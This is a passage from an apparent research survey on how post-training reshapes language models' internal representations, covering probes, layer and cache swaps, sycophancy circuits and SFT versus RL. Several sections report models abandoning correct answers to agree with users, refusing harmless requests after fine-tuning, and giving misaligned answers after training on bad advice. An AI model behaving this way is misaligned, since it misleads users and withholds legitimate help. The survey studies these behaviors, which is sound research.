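Adding the direction to the activations made the models mention tests more often. In the 7B model, this effect grew with each stage of training. In the 32B model, it was strongest in the base version and weaker after SFT, even though SFT had made the concept easier to detect. So a concept that is easier to detect doesn't necessarily have more influence on what the model says.

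### Partisan orientation in Llama 3.1 8B

Tam's work on partisanship shows how easily researchers can read too much into a direction that survives post-training. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) trained a probe on layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to tell Republicans from Democrats, using 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. The probe reached an AUC of 0.935. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) applied the same probe to the base model and concluded that post-training leaves the model's partisan structure intact but disconnects it from the output.

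Both models received 84 unfinished sentences, such as "Medicare for All would" and "The best way to cook a steak is". The base model's scores ranged from −0.50 to 1.25, and the Instruct model's from −0.01 to 0.39. The standard deviation, which is less sensitive to the two most extreme prompts, fell from 0.235 to 0.07. In their completions, the base model called Medicare for All a disaster, while the Instruct model described it neutrally as a proposed reform.

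Tam fitted the probe on the Instruct model, so these scores can't show that the base model has the same partisan direction. Tam acknowledges in a footnote that the base model's scores can't be interpreted as partisan without a probe fitted on that model. The problem is more serious for this probe than for Du and colleagues' truth direction. A simple mean difference separated the tweets with an AUC of only 0.715, so most of the probe's success came from adjusting to how the Instruct model's activations vary. If the base model's activations vary differently, the same weights may measure something else there.

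Even in the Instruct model, the scores on these prompts don't mean much politically. Their average was 0.169, further to the Republican side than the average Republican tweet (0.080), although the answers were balanced. Tam used a sparse dictionary to break down this average and found that 68% came from a constant that was the same for every prompt. Most of the features' contribution came from a single feature that responds to numbered lists and formal prose, a style that Republican members of Congress happened to use more in their tweets.

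Tam picked out five features in the same dictionary that had recognizable political content, such as progressive advocacy or attacks on Joe Biden. None of them was active in the Instruct model on any of the 84 prompts, but they were also rare in the base model. Tam describes seven activations there, out of 420 possible combinations of feature and prompt, and three of those were on prompts about a healthy breakfast, retirement savings and buying a car.

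The dictionary represents every prompt with exactly 64 active features. On average, only 18 of these (28%) were the same in both models, or about 16% of the features active in either. This overlap is toward the low end of the range Galichin and colleagues found. Across all prompts, the number of different features in use fell from 706 to 244.

The base model's count of 706 may be too high because Tam trained the dictionary on the Instruct model's activations. The dictionary assigns 64 features to each base activation even if none of them fits well, and these poor fits could be spread across many different features.

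Prompt format could also have produced much of the difference. Tam does not state whether the Instruct model received the sentences as raw text or inside its chat template. The Instruct model's answers often restart the sentence, as a chat reply would, while the base model continues it. In Tam's earlier experiments, the same Instruct model mostly continued similar sentences, although Tam was steering it at the time.

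If only the Instruct model's prompts used the template, they would all have ended with the same template token, while the base model's prompts would have ended with whichever word the sentence broke off at. That difference alone would bring the Instruct model's scores closer together and reduce the number of different features. To rule this out, researchers would have to give both models the same layout and fit a separate probe in each. They could also check whether scores along unrelated directions move closer together by the same amount.

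Tam's steering experiment doesn't settle the matter either. Tam added individual features to both models' activations and found that the partisan score shifted equally in both, which seems to show that the base and Instruct models represent partisanship alike. But the equality follows from arithmetic. If d is the added direction, α its strength and w the probe, then

(h + αd) · w − h · w = α (d · w)

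The result doesn't depend on h, so it would be the same for a model with random weights.

When pushed along the anti-Biden feature, the base model called federal diversity programs a joke, while the Instruct model went on describing what they aim to do. This suggests that the path from these individual features to the output may be weaker after post-training, or that the features may need a stronger push. Tam's conclusion that post-training has cut the causal path from partisan directions to the output is too strong, because in the earlier study, pushing the same Instruct model along the full probe direction at the same layer reversed its stance on several issues.

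Llama 3.1 8B Instruct clearly has a direction that separates the two parties' tweets, and the base model probably has a similar one. Post-training could still have greatly changed which features are active, because a probe's score depends on only one component of a 4,096-dimensional vector, and most of the features in the rest of the vector can change without affecting it. Probes could detect a partisan direction equally well in two assistants trained from this base, even though a question about health care might activate it strongly in one and hardly at all in the other.

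## Whether answers use what the model represents

Laubrock tested six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions, scoring probes and answers against the same known truth. Post-training made answers to one kind of question worse on average and repaired answers to another, although probes could find the necessary information in both the base and post-trained models.

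### Sensitivity and criterion

Laubrock asked each model, in German, whether a human or an AI had written a text. A text's score was the log-probability of the answer "AI" minus the log-probability of the answer "human". Signal detection theory, a framework from psychology, describes such scores with two numbers. Sensitivity, or d′, measures how well the scores separate AI texts from human ones:

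d′ = √2 · z(AUC)

Here z is the inverse of the normal distribution function. An AUC of 0.5 gives a d′ of 0, an AUC of 0.76 gives about 1, and an AUC of 0.24 gives about −1. The other number, the criterion, measures the model's overall bias toward one answer.

Suppose the model's "AI" scores average −2 for AI texts and −3 for human texts. The model answers "human" almost every time, but it mostly ranks the texts correctly, and adding 2.5 to every score would fix most of its answers. If the averages were instead −3 for AI texts and −2 for human texts, adding a constant to every score would still leave the human texts with the higher average. A bias toward one answer therefore can't explain a d′ clearly below zero.

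*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) attributes most gaps between probes and answers to a misplaced threshold. In its tests, the difference between a model's scores for "yes" and "no" already ranked the items well. Correcting a single constant raised accuracy from 50% to 81% in a model with 0.6 billion parameters and from 85% to 94% in one with 8 billion. Laubrock accepts that thresholds can be wrong but points out that a wrong threshold can't produce the below-zero results.

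### Who wrote the text

Laubrock used three sets of German texts, each with AI-written counterparts: short chat messages by students, segments of local newspaper articles, and textbook summaries. Probes at the last position of the prompt, two thirds of the way through the network, distinguished human-written from AI-written texts well, but the model's answers mostly did not.

| Texts | Probes, median d′ | Word-count classifier, d′ | Base models' answers, median d′ | Post-trained models' answers, median d′ |
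|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 1.35 | 1.73 | −0.22 | −0.71 |
| Newspaper segments | 2.66 | near maximum | 0.03 | −0.21 |
| Textbook summaries | 3.70 | near maximum | 0.22 | −0.03 |

Post-training lowered d′ in 14 of 18 comparisons (six models, three sets of texts) when both versions of each model received the same plain prompt. The average change was −0.34 (95% confidence interval −0.56 to −0.11). Where developers had released intermediate checkpoints, most of the decline came with SFT. On the textbook summaries, for example, d′ for the answers of Apertus 1.5 8B, an open Swiss model, fell from 0.43 to −0.04 after SFT and then stayed near zero.

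The decline doesn't hold for every model. The mean change across three wordings of the prompt was −0.29, but only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a decrease with all three wordings. In 23 of 36 conditions, the model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts, so d′ mostly describes the ranking behind the answers rather than how many were wrong.

On the chats, a simple classifier that used only word frequencies did at least as well as the probes, and so did a probe that averaged the tokens' input vectors before any layer had processed them. This limits what we can conclude about the models' knowledge. Their answers failed to use ordinary cues of vocabulary and style, but that doesn't show that the models were concealing a concept of AI authorship.

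A model could also get a d′ below zero by applying one fixed rule to all texts, without interpreting the right information in reverse. When Laubrock applied probes trained on the newspaper segments to the chats, the probes ranked the chats in the wrong order, with a d′ of about −0.5. Most post-trained models treated long words, nouns and adjectives as signs of AI writing, but the AI messages in this set imitated a group chat, and the students used more long words and adjectives.

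Most models did better with sixteen labeled examples in the prompt, as one would expect if part of the problem was a wrong idea of what AI text looks like. Even with the examples, however, the post-trained model still did worse than its base model in all five comparisons.

The problem may be different in larger models. In a pilot test, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which had written the AI chat messages, identified at most 7% and 14% of their own messages as AI-written. But Opus's confidence ratings ranked the messages correctly more often than not, with an AUC between 0.69 and 0.90 depending on the prompt. Much of Opus's problem was evidently that it set too high a threshold for calling a message AI-written.

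### How much a stated base rate counts

Laubrock also told the models what share of the texts came from an AI. If this share rises from 20% to 80%, an ideal observer raises every score by the change in the prior log-odds:

ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.2/0.8) = ln 16 ≈ 2.77 nats

The base models raised their scores by only 0.18 to 1.40 nats. After post-training, five of the six models raised theirs by 3.67 to 10.93 nats, and the amount varied between texts. The sixth, the reasoning version of OLMo 3 7B, hardly changed.

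Part of the increase reflects a general change of scale, because post-trained models gave more extreme scores to everything, including texts of the same kind. Relative to that spread, the shift was 0.9 to 3.3 standard deviations in the base models and 2.0 to 5.3 in the post-trained ones, a much smaller difference than in the raw scores. The shift also depended on wording. For Gemma 3 4B, naming the human share first cut it from 10.65 to 5.61 nats. Laubrock speculates that a post-trained model treats the sentence less as background information and more as a hint about the expected answer.

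### Negated statements

Nobody else can repeat the authorship tests exactly, because Laubrock can't share the German texts. The second main test uses 748 publicly available pairs of true and false statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." A probe at the last position reached the highest measurable d′, 4.54, in every base model.

| Model | Base model's answers, d′ | Post-trained model's answers, d′ | Probe after post-training, d′ |
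|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.10 | 4.54 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 3.46 | 4.34 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B (reasoning) | 4.54 | 3.80 | 4.31 |

Post-training fixed the answers of the four models that had answered badly. OLMo 2 and Apertus, whose base models almost always answered "False", had improved by the end of supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The Gemma results are weaker evidence because those base models gave the words "True" and "False" only about a fifth to a quarter of the total probability.

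Laubrock trained a probe on the simple statements and applied it to the negated ones. In the base models, the probe ranked the negated statements in the wrong order (−1.28 for OLMo 2 and −1.43 for Apertus). These models may have represented whether the city and the country belong together, regardless of the "not". After SFT, the same kind of probe ranked the negated statements correctly.

For affirmative statements about miscellaneous facts, post-training changed the answers much less in most models. In the OLMo 2 base model, for example, the answers (1.79) were already close to the probe (2.15), so there was little unused information to recover.

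Results were less clear on a test of 1,600 genuine and fake hotel reviews. Probes again distinguished the two well, with a d′ of about 2.5 to 3.0, while the d′ of the models' answers stayed between 0.00 and 0.86. Most of the base models had mainly treated positive reviews as genuine. Post-training largely removed this bias in five of the six models but didn't consistently improve the answers.

### Where the changes are

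To test whether post-training changes only the final step, Laubrock joined the lower layers of one version of a model to the upper layers of the other. If it did, the combined model would answer like the version that supplied its last layers. On the textbook summaries, Apertus had a d′ of 0.43 before SFT and −0.04 after it. With the first 8 of its 32 layers from the base model and the other 24 from the SFT model, it scored 0.59. With the first 8 from the SFT model and the other 24 from the base model, it scored −0.50. In OLMo 2, the first 6 SFT layers were enough to produce the full decline.

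These combinations sometimes scored outside the range of both originals. Apertus reached 0.73 with only its first layer taken from the SFT model. The experiment therefore shows that the early layers' weights can carry the difference, but it doesn't show that those layers compute it.

Laubrock then swapped the two versions' residual streams at selected positions. At layer 16, d′ stayed near zero (−0.11) when the SFT version of Apertus was given the base model's vectors for the text itself. It rose to 0.41 when the SFT version was given the base model's vectors for the positions after the text, which contain the question and the cue to answer. OLMo 2 showed the same pattern, and in both models swapping the text's vectors had no effect from layer 14 onward. In lower layers, those vectors accounted for roughly a quarter to two thirds of the difference between the two versions in Apertus, but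 none of it in OLMo 2.

The readout can change in early layers because the positions after the text receive information from it at every layer, and what they receive depends partly on their own vectors. A change in the first few layers can therefore alter what information reaches the question, even if every later layer stays the same.

Laubrock got a similar result by transferring probes between the base and final models. At the text positions, a probe from one version lost at most 0.15 in d′ on average when used on the other. This is a weak test for the newspaper and textbook sets, where most probes were at their maximum, but the loss was also small on the chats. At the last position, the average loss in the upper third of the network was 0.7 to 1.9. In four of the six models, even probes trained separately on each version found less information there after post-training, on at least one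 set of texts. Post-training had therefore changed some of what these models represented at that position, as well as how they used it.

For negated statements, the improvement from SFT depended on the middle layers, roughly 9 to 16. In Apertus, most of it appeared at the positions after the statement, while in OLMo 2, much of it appeared first in the statement's own vectors. Inserting the OLMo 2 SFT model's vectors for the statement into the otherwise unchanged base model at layer 12 transferred 82% of the improvement. The effect was nearly as large (75%) when the statement came before the question, so SFT must have changed how OLMo 2 encodes a negated statement regardless of the task. The upper layers of the OLMo 2 base model could already use this information once the lower layers had encoded it correctly.

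The truth probes could not have detected this, because Laubrock trained them only at the last position. By the middle of the network, the repair had reached the positions after the statement in all four models tested. But these positions already contained information from the statement, so an exchange at that depth shows where the difference is at that point but not where it arose.

### Changing the readout with 2,000 examples

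To test whether training data can determine the direction of such changes, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 7B base model in five ways. All five versions used the same 20,000 conversations from the model's original SFT data. Four also included about 2,000 judgments of German news texts, each version with a different kind of label: correct labels, random labels, labels that called the more formal texts AI-written, or labels for an unrelated question about the topic. Laubrock ran each version three times and averaged the results.

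| Added judgments | New texts like the training texts, d′ | Newspaper segments, d′ | Textbook summaries, d′ | Chat messages, d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.30 | −0.06 | −0.12 | 0.04 |
| Correct labels | 4.28 | 2.18 | 1.39 | −0.58 |
| Formal texts labeled AI | 0.11 | −0.35 | 0.32 | −0.29 |
| Random labels | 0.13 | −0.06 | 0.03 | −0.21 |
| Unrelated topic question | 0.04 | −0.19 | −0.03 | 0.04 |

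Correct labels greatly improved the answers' scores on news and textbooks but pushed them below zero on chats. The stereotype that formal texts are AI-written helped on the textbook summaries, where the AI texts were more formal. On the newspaper segments, where the AI texts were less formal, its effect was negative but not reliably different from that of random labels.

At the text positions, probes transferred well between the base model and each fine-tuned model tested, with a loss of at most 0.02 apart from one loss of 0.15 after training with correct labels. Laubrock didn't run this check on the models trained on the topic question. At the last position, the loss on the newspaper segments was 2.09 after training with correct labels and 0.22 after training with no added judgments.

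A plausible explanation for the result on the chats is that fine-tuning connected the models' answers to a signal the base model already had, which works for news but misleads on chats. Laubrock trained a probe on the base model's representations of news texts and applied it to the chats, which it also ranked in the wrong order. The probe's scores for individual chats had a correlation of 0.68 with the answers of the models trained on correct labels, but only 0.04 with those of the models trained on random labels. Word-frequency classifiers trained on the same news texts predicted the answers less well than the probe did.

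This is the clearest evidence in Laubrock's study that a small amount of training can change answers while leaving the representation of the text almost unchanged. The experiment doesn't explain why the official post-training made authorship answers worse, because training on the 20,000 conversations alone did not reproduce that decline.

Laubrock searched the official SFT data for possible causes. OLMo 2's data contained 2,685 requests to judge statements true or false, and Apertus's contained an estimated 2,300. The search found no requests to judge authorship in either dataset, though it may have missed some that were worded differently. This fits the idea that SFT repairs the kinds of judgment included in its data and can distort those left out.

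### When the user suggests an answer

Laubrock guesses that post-trained models treat a base rate as a hint. This would resemble sycophancy, a better-known problem in which a model agrees with the user at the expense of accuracy. The model may represent the right answer and still give the wrong one. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, studied multiple-choice science questions that models answered correctly until the user said something like "I believe the answer is (B)".

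In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the opinion began to affect the vector at the last position around layer 12, but the answer wasn't fixed until after layer 16. Chen and colleagues traced the opinion to a few early attention heads, the parts of a layer that copy information between positions. When they replaced the outputs of four of these heads with those from a run without the opinion, the share of sycophantic answers fell from 100% to 13.5%. Heads in later layers retrieved the answer.

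Both groups of heads already exist in the base model. The base and Instruct models share seven of their ten most influential early heads and nine of their ten most influential late heads. Chen and colleagues measured a head's influence as the share of the change in answer scores that replacing its output could undo. The top late heads averaged about 0.12 in both models, while the top early heads averaged 0.051 in the base model and 0.116 in the Instruct model. Chen and colleagues conclude that post-training leaves answer retrieval almost untouched and amplifies the components that carry the user's opinion.

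The doubling probably overstates the amplification, because the ten early heads were chosen for their strength in the Instruct model, which favors that model in the comparison. Across all early heads, influence grew by a factor of about 1.3. The measure is also relative to the opinion's total effect in each model, so an increase means that these heads account for a larger share of that effect, not that the opinion sways the Instruct model more. Some of the increase could also come from the prompt format, since the base model received plain text and the Instruct model received a chat template.

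Prompt format can distort comparisons of how often base and post-trained models give in to misleading cues. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reported that four of five base models gave in less than 4% as often as their post-trained versions. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) later found that most base models rarely answer correctly in chat format, so they have few correct answers to give up. In plain text, they often gave in, and post-training significantly reduced this in four of six models.

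Gupta and colleagues also fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples that contained no misleading cues. In chat format, the resulting model followed misleading cues at least as often as a version trained on the full Tülu 3 SFT data. A few attention heads that the base model already had were responsible for much of this effect. Assistant training can therefore produce sycophancy as a side effect, by activating existing mechanisms in chat format. The final reinforcement learning stage of Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 increased the effect of cues in 12 of 13 tests.

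How often a model switches to a suggested answer also depends on how much more probable its original answer was. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured the log-probability lead of the model's own answer over the suggested one, and how much the suggestion reduced it. The answer can switch only if the suggestion removes the whole lead. Post-training made the typical lead over the second-ranked answer 2 to 20 times as large, so a model could switch less often even if suggestions shifted its log-probabilities just as much. Suggestions from a professor already influenced the base models more than those from an unreliable stranger, and this was almost always still true after post-training.

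The tendency to give in during a conversation mostly emerged in post-training. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models usually kept their answers, while every post-trained model abandoned its answers more often than its base did. This was already true after SFT, and *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) likewise finds that preference training often adds little sycophancy beyond pretraining and SFT. Chen and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, responses to an objection that named no alternative relied on largely different early attention heads from responses to a stated opinion, which may explain why the two kinds of sycophancy have different origins. But the base models may have kept their answers partly because repeating an earlier answer is a likely way to continue a text.

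Two assistants trained from the same base model can be swayed in different situations. When the user named a wrong answer in a second message, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave up nearly all of the answers it had held most firmly. The Tülu 3 versions, which share its base model, gave up between a third and three quarters of theirs, depending on the training stage. When the cue was in the original prompt instead, Gupta and colleagues found that it affected the final Tülu 3 model more than Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

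## Swapping layers and stored states between base and post-trained models

Swaps like Laubrock's can help show whether a model uses the information that probes find, which the probes themselves can't show. If replacing some of a model's layers or activations with another model's changes the output, the replaced part must affect that output.

### A circuit the base model already had

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024), Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues studied how models keep track of objects in boxes. Each prompt described the contents of seven boxes and asked about one of them. Llama-7B named the right object 66% of the time, while two versions fine-tuned only on arithmetic reached 82%.

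In Llama-7B, Prakash and colleagues found 72 attention heads that could do the task alone. Accuracy stayed at 66% when they replaced every other head's output with its average. The same heads reached 72% and 73% accuracy in the arithmetic models, while random sets of heads scored almost zero. In all the models, some of these heads located the right object's position in the text, others passed the position on, and a third group used it to retrieve the object. When the researchers copied the third group's outputs from an arithmetic model into Llama-7B, its accuracy rose to the arithmetic model's level.

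They conclude that fine-tuning enhanced an existing mechanism without fundamentally changing it. However, the arithmetic models' own circuits had 175 heads, including most of the original 72, so training had also added about a hundred. The copying experiment also can't show which step improved. The fetching heads' output is close to the answer, so copying it carries over any improvement made at earlier steps in the arithmetic model.

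### States that neither model would reach

A hybrid can also enter states that neither model would reach by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a model's natural states fill a disk of radius r, with one state at the right edge and another at the top edge. A patch that takes the horizontal coordinate from the first and the vertical coordinate from the second produces a point √2 · r from the center, about 41% farther out than the disk's edge. The researchers also measured such departures from natural states in three common intervention methods.

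Some departures from a model's normal states are harmless. If the next layer multiplies the state h by a matrix W, adding a vector v with Wv = 0 leaves the product unchanged. Other departures activate pathways that are normally inactive, and the output may then match the researcher's prediction for the wrong reason.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) analyzes one way this can happen. Suppose two inputs differ by 10 along a direction that later layers ignore, and have the same value along a perpendicular direction that affects the output. If a researcher swaps only the component along the diagonal between these directions, the state moves by 5 along each. The output changes, although the model never used either direction to distinguish the inputs.

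Swapping whole vectors avoids this problem, but the receiving layers still get states from a model they were not trained with. In Laubrock's layer swaps on the textbook summaries, 10 of 36 hybrids scored reliably outside the range of the two models they came from. Only 1 of 28 did so on a control task of judging miscellaneous facts, so joining layers doesn't disrupt judgments in general. But the models were good at the control task and close to chance on the summaries, where a small disturbance can easily change how a model ranks the texts.

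### The four-cell test

When a trained behavior depends on a model's late layers, those layers might work just as well on the base model's earlier states, or they might depend on changes that training made to the earlier layers. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (Zhou, 2026) distinguishes these cases by testing all four combinations of early and late layers from the base and post-trained models.

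Let B be a base model and D a descendant, meaning a model made from B by further training. Both are split at the same layer, typically about 60% of the way through. U_B and U_D are the states that each model's early layers produce, and L_B and L_D are the late layers. The two models continue the same prompt until they first disagree about the next token. At that point, D prefers the token t_D and B prefers t_B. The score for any combination of early states U and late layers L is

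Y(U, L) = logit(t_D) − logit(t_B)

A logit is a token's score before the model converts scores into probabilities, so Y is the logarithm of the odds between the two tokens. The effect of replacing the base model's late layers with the descendant's is

Δ_B = Y(U_B, L_D) − Y(U_B, L_B) on the base model's states

Δ_D = Y(U_D, L_D) − Y(U_D, L_B) on the descendant's states

and the interaction is the difference between these differences:

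C = Δ_D − Δ_B

Zhou applied the test to five base models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and their official instruction-tuned versions. On average, the instruction-tuned late layers added 0.76 logits when run on the base model's states, which multiplies the odds of the instruction-tuned model's token by about 2.1. When run on their own model's states, they added 2.44 logits, which multiplies the odds by about 11.5. The interaction, which is the difference between these two effects, averaged 1.68 logits and ranged from 1.25 to 2.53 across the five pairs.

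The total difference between the two models has three parts:

Y(U_D, L_D) − Y(U_B, L_B) = [ Y(U_D, L_B) − Y(U_B, L_B) ] + Δ_B + C

The part in brackets is the effect of changing only the early layers, Δ_B is the effect of changing only the late ones, and C is the interaction, the extra effect of making both changes together. C can therefore be zero even if the early layers changed. C is also symmetric. It equals the extra effect of the new early states when the new late layers follow them, so it can't show which change depends on the other.

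OpenMath2, a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on mathematics, gave a very different result. On math prompts, its late layers added 3.43 logits when run on the base model's states and 3.28 when run on its own, so the interaction was close to zero. Late layers can evidently produce a large learned effect even when the early layers had no math training.

On a common set of 1,400 prompts, the interaction ranged from −0.54 (OpenMath2) to 2.20 (the final Tülu 3 model) across seven descendants of Llama 3.1 8B. It was 0.46 after Tülu's SFT stage and 1.73 after DPO. Two models that Zhou trained further on code or biomedical text had interactions near zero, so additional training doesn't always produce a positive one. These comparisons are only descriptive, because the released models differ in data, method and amount of training. Each descendant's interaction is also measured on the tokens where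 it disagrees with the base model, so the tokens differ between descendants.

Zhou checked whether the hybrids themselves could have created the effect. Correcting for a rotation between the two models' coordinates barely changed the average interaction (from 1.61 to 1.62), and the interaction stayed positive at every split Zhou tried between 40% of the network's depth and the last layer. But when the instruction-tuned late layers ran on the base model's states, they changed the most likely token in 49% of cases and made it the instruction-tuned model's token in only 22%. In about 26% of cases, they switched to some other token, often presumably one that neither model would have chosen. Part of the interaction may therefore come from late layers handling unfamiliar states badly.

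### The same responses, learned in two ways

To isolate one cause, Zhou fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B base models on short problems whose answers had to be in plain text, JSON, XML or spelled backward. One version of each model was told which format to use in an ordinary instruction, while the other received a code invented for that format, such as DAX. Both versions used the same problems, target responses and number of training steps. Zhou trained each version three times with different random seeds.

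| Base model and run | Interaction, ordinary instructions | Interaction, invented codes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, run 1 | 0.83 | 3.88 | 3.05 |
| Qwen3-4B, run 2 | 0.37 | 9.87 | 9.50 |
| Qwen3-4B, run 3 | 1.58 | 5.71 | 4.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, run 1 | −4.55 | −2.45 | 2.09 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, run 2 | −6.22 | −2.50 | 3.72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, run 3 | −3.82 | 2.91 | 6.73 |

The average difference was 5.56 logits for Qwen and 4.18 for Llama. Zhou interprets this to mean that a base model can already represent a request for JSON, so new late layers can work with its states, but that it has no meaning for DAX, so the early layers have to learn one.

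The direction of the difference is more reliable than its size. When Zhou scored only the target token, without comparing it to another, the difference for Qwen fell to 2.15 logits, with a confidence interval that barely excluded zero. For Llama, the interaction was negative in five of the six trained models, so the new late layers had more effect on the base model's states than on states from their own early layers. The codes made the late layers more dependent on their own early layers than instructions did, but the late layers were not always dependent on them in absolute terms.

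All the trained models used the requested form at least 99.8% of the time, and the total size of the weight changes was nearly the same for models trained from the same base. You couldn't have told from their responses or the size of the update that the early and late layers contributed differently to the behavior in different versions. Similarly, in ordinary post-training, a large change in behavior may need little change to the states that the late layers receive, as with OpenMath2, or may depend heavily on such changes, as with the instruction-tuned models. However, Zhou's two versions did not learn exactly the same behavior, since one follows instructions and the other follows codes.

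### Swapping what a model has stored about the prompt

When a model processes a token, each attention layer stores two vectors for it, a key and a value. Later tokens use the key to determine how strongly to attend to that token, and the value is the information they receive from it. In standard models, earlier positions influence later ones only through this key-value cache. A model that writes an answer from another model's cache therefore uses its own weights but the other model's processing of the prompt.

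Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, used such swaps to find where fine-tuned behavior arises. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama 3.1 8B on 12 separate tasks with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. All three models were already instruction-tuned, so the experiment compares an instruction-tuned model with a further-trained version of itself. Below, "original model" means the instruction-tuned model, not a base model.

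For each task, Loos and Eberle gave the original model the fine-tuned model's cache, and vice versa. They swapped the cache for all prompt tokens except the last, for the whole prompt, or for the prompt and the answer so far.

| Fine-tuned behavior | Original model with the fine-tuned cache | Fine-tuned model with the original cache |
|---|---|---|
| Answering in German, writing in lowercase, refusing harmless requests | Mostly appears | Mostly vanishes |
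| Reasoning step by step when told not to, Qwen models | Mostly appears | Mostly vanishes |
| The same, Llama | Appears | Remains |
| Misaligned answers after training on bad advice (three tasks), endorsing users' false claims | Appears to a substantial degree, often only with more of the cache | Mostly vanishes |
| Extracting records in a special format, parsing commands, transcribing Georgian and Hungarian words into phonetic symbols | Mostly absent, partial for transcription | Mostly remains |

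For example, Qwen2.5 gave misaligned answers to 7.2% of general questions after training on bad medical advice. The original model gave none by itself, but gave them to 4.8% of the questions when it used the fine-tuned model's full cache. Lowercase writing in Qwen2.5 was an exception to the general pattern because it transferred only partially in both directions.

The behaviors that transferred were mostly things the original model could already do. A suitable prompt can make it write in German or refuse a harmless request, and the altered cache seems to work much like such a prompt. The tasks that did not transfer required knowledge that appeared only in the training data. The command-parsing task used 117 types of intent and 77 labels that the prompts never listed. Loos and Eberle note that a cache optimized for the purpose can carry reasoning skills, so their result applies only to what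 ordinary fine-tuning stores in the cache.

When the fine-tuned models parsed commands using the original cache for both the prompt and the answer so far, 17% to 41% of their outputs ended in repetition loops. These hybrids clearly broke down, so their failure doesn't show that the only problem was information missing from the original cache.

The training method also affected the results. With LoRA's standard learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, Qwen2.5 stopped answering in German when given the original cache. At ten times that rate, 64% of its answers stayed German, and at twenty times, 86%. When Loos and Eberle instead trained all of the model's weights, at the highest rate they tried for that method, it answered almost entirely in German, but its cache produced German in only 21% of the original model's answers. All these models learned the same behavior from the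 same examples, so this is closer than Zhou's experiment to a case where only the internal organization differs. Here, that organization depended on how the model was trained.

### Which positions carry the behavior

To find out which tokens mattered, Loos and Eberle extended the swapped part of the cache one token at a time. They measured how close the hybrid's next-token probabilities were to each model's:

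s = D_orig / ( D_orig + D_ft )

D_orig and D_ft are the hybrid's average KL divergences from the original and the fine-tuned model. If they are 0.3 and 0.1 nats, s is 0.75, so the hybrid is closer to the fine-tuned model. A weakness of s is that it can also change when the hybrid moves away from both models.

For German, lowercase writing, step-by-step reasoning and two of the three kinds of bad advice, s in Qwen2.5 rose quickly within the system prompt. It hardly changed over the user's message, then rose further at the template tokens just before the answer, especially the last one. In Qwen3.5, which had no system prompt in these tests, nearly all of the shift for conventions such as German and for the misaligned and agreeable behaviors occurred at the nine template tokens between the user's message and the answer. Every training example contained the same system-prompt and template tokens,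 which may make it easy for training to store a general tendency there.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues, in *The Piggyback Hypothesis of Generalization*, found similar positions in models that gave misaligned answers on many topics after training on bad financial advice. Restoring the original cache only for the tokens before the user's message raised Llama 3.1 8B's alignment score on general questions, as rated by a judge model, from 40.8 to 90.4. Small changes to the wording of those tokens also helped considerably, while similar changes to the question had little effect on average. In Qwen3-8B, restoring the cache for the tokens after the message helped, but restoring it for those before the message did not. The researchers speculate that Qwen3-8B's developers had varied the system prompt during post-training, which would have made any fixed opening less useful for storing a tendency.

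*The Persona Hierarchy Model*, by some of the same researchers, seems to differ on which positions make a behavior spread, but the two papers use "spread" in different senses. A tendency stored in a fixed system prompt can affect every topic discussed under that prompt and still disappear when the prompt changes. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models, for example to mention goblins, under 15 different system prompts and then restored the original activations at one layer. Behavior that spread to other prompts depended more on the template tokens that open the assistant's turn, while behavior that stayed tied to its training prompt depended more on the system-prompt positions.

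The findings on complete post-training partly fit this picture. In the crosscoder work, much of the difference between Gemma's base and chat versions was at template tokens. In Laubrock's authorship tests, the positions after the text mattered most, but in the lower layers of OLMo 2 the instruction before the text accounted for about a third to a half of the change. Those prompts contained no template, so the effect doesn't require special tokens. As in the truth tests, finding a change at such positions doesn't show where it arose. Loos and Eberle warn that finding the same positions in several studies doesn't establish a common mechanism.

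Their own experiments leave open whether official post-training depends on the cache as much as narrow fine-tuning does. They cite one study that gave instruction-tuned models the caches of their base models. Most of the tested models became more harmful, which suggests that their safety training works partly by changing how they process the prompt.

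## Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning compared on the same base

Many of the released models in the earlier comparisons had gone through several kinds of post-training. To separate their effects, researchers train copies of one model with different methods. In these experiments, reinforcement learning usually changes a model's features, and its behavior unrelated to the training, less than supervised fine-tuning. However, the two methods usually differ in more than one way.

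### The same problems, two kinds of training

For *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained two copies each of Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on the same 47,000 math problems. They trained one copy of each with RLVR, without a KL penalty, and the other with SFT on worked solutions written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. Both methods greatly improved math scores, but their effects on other subjects were very different.

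| Model and test | Base | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 40.0% | 69.2% | 71.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CommonsenseQA | 77.6% | 30.1% | 76.1% |
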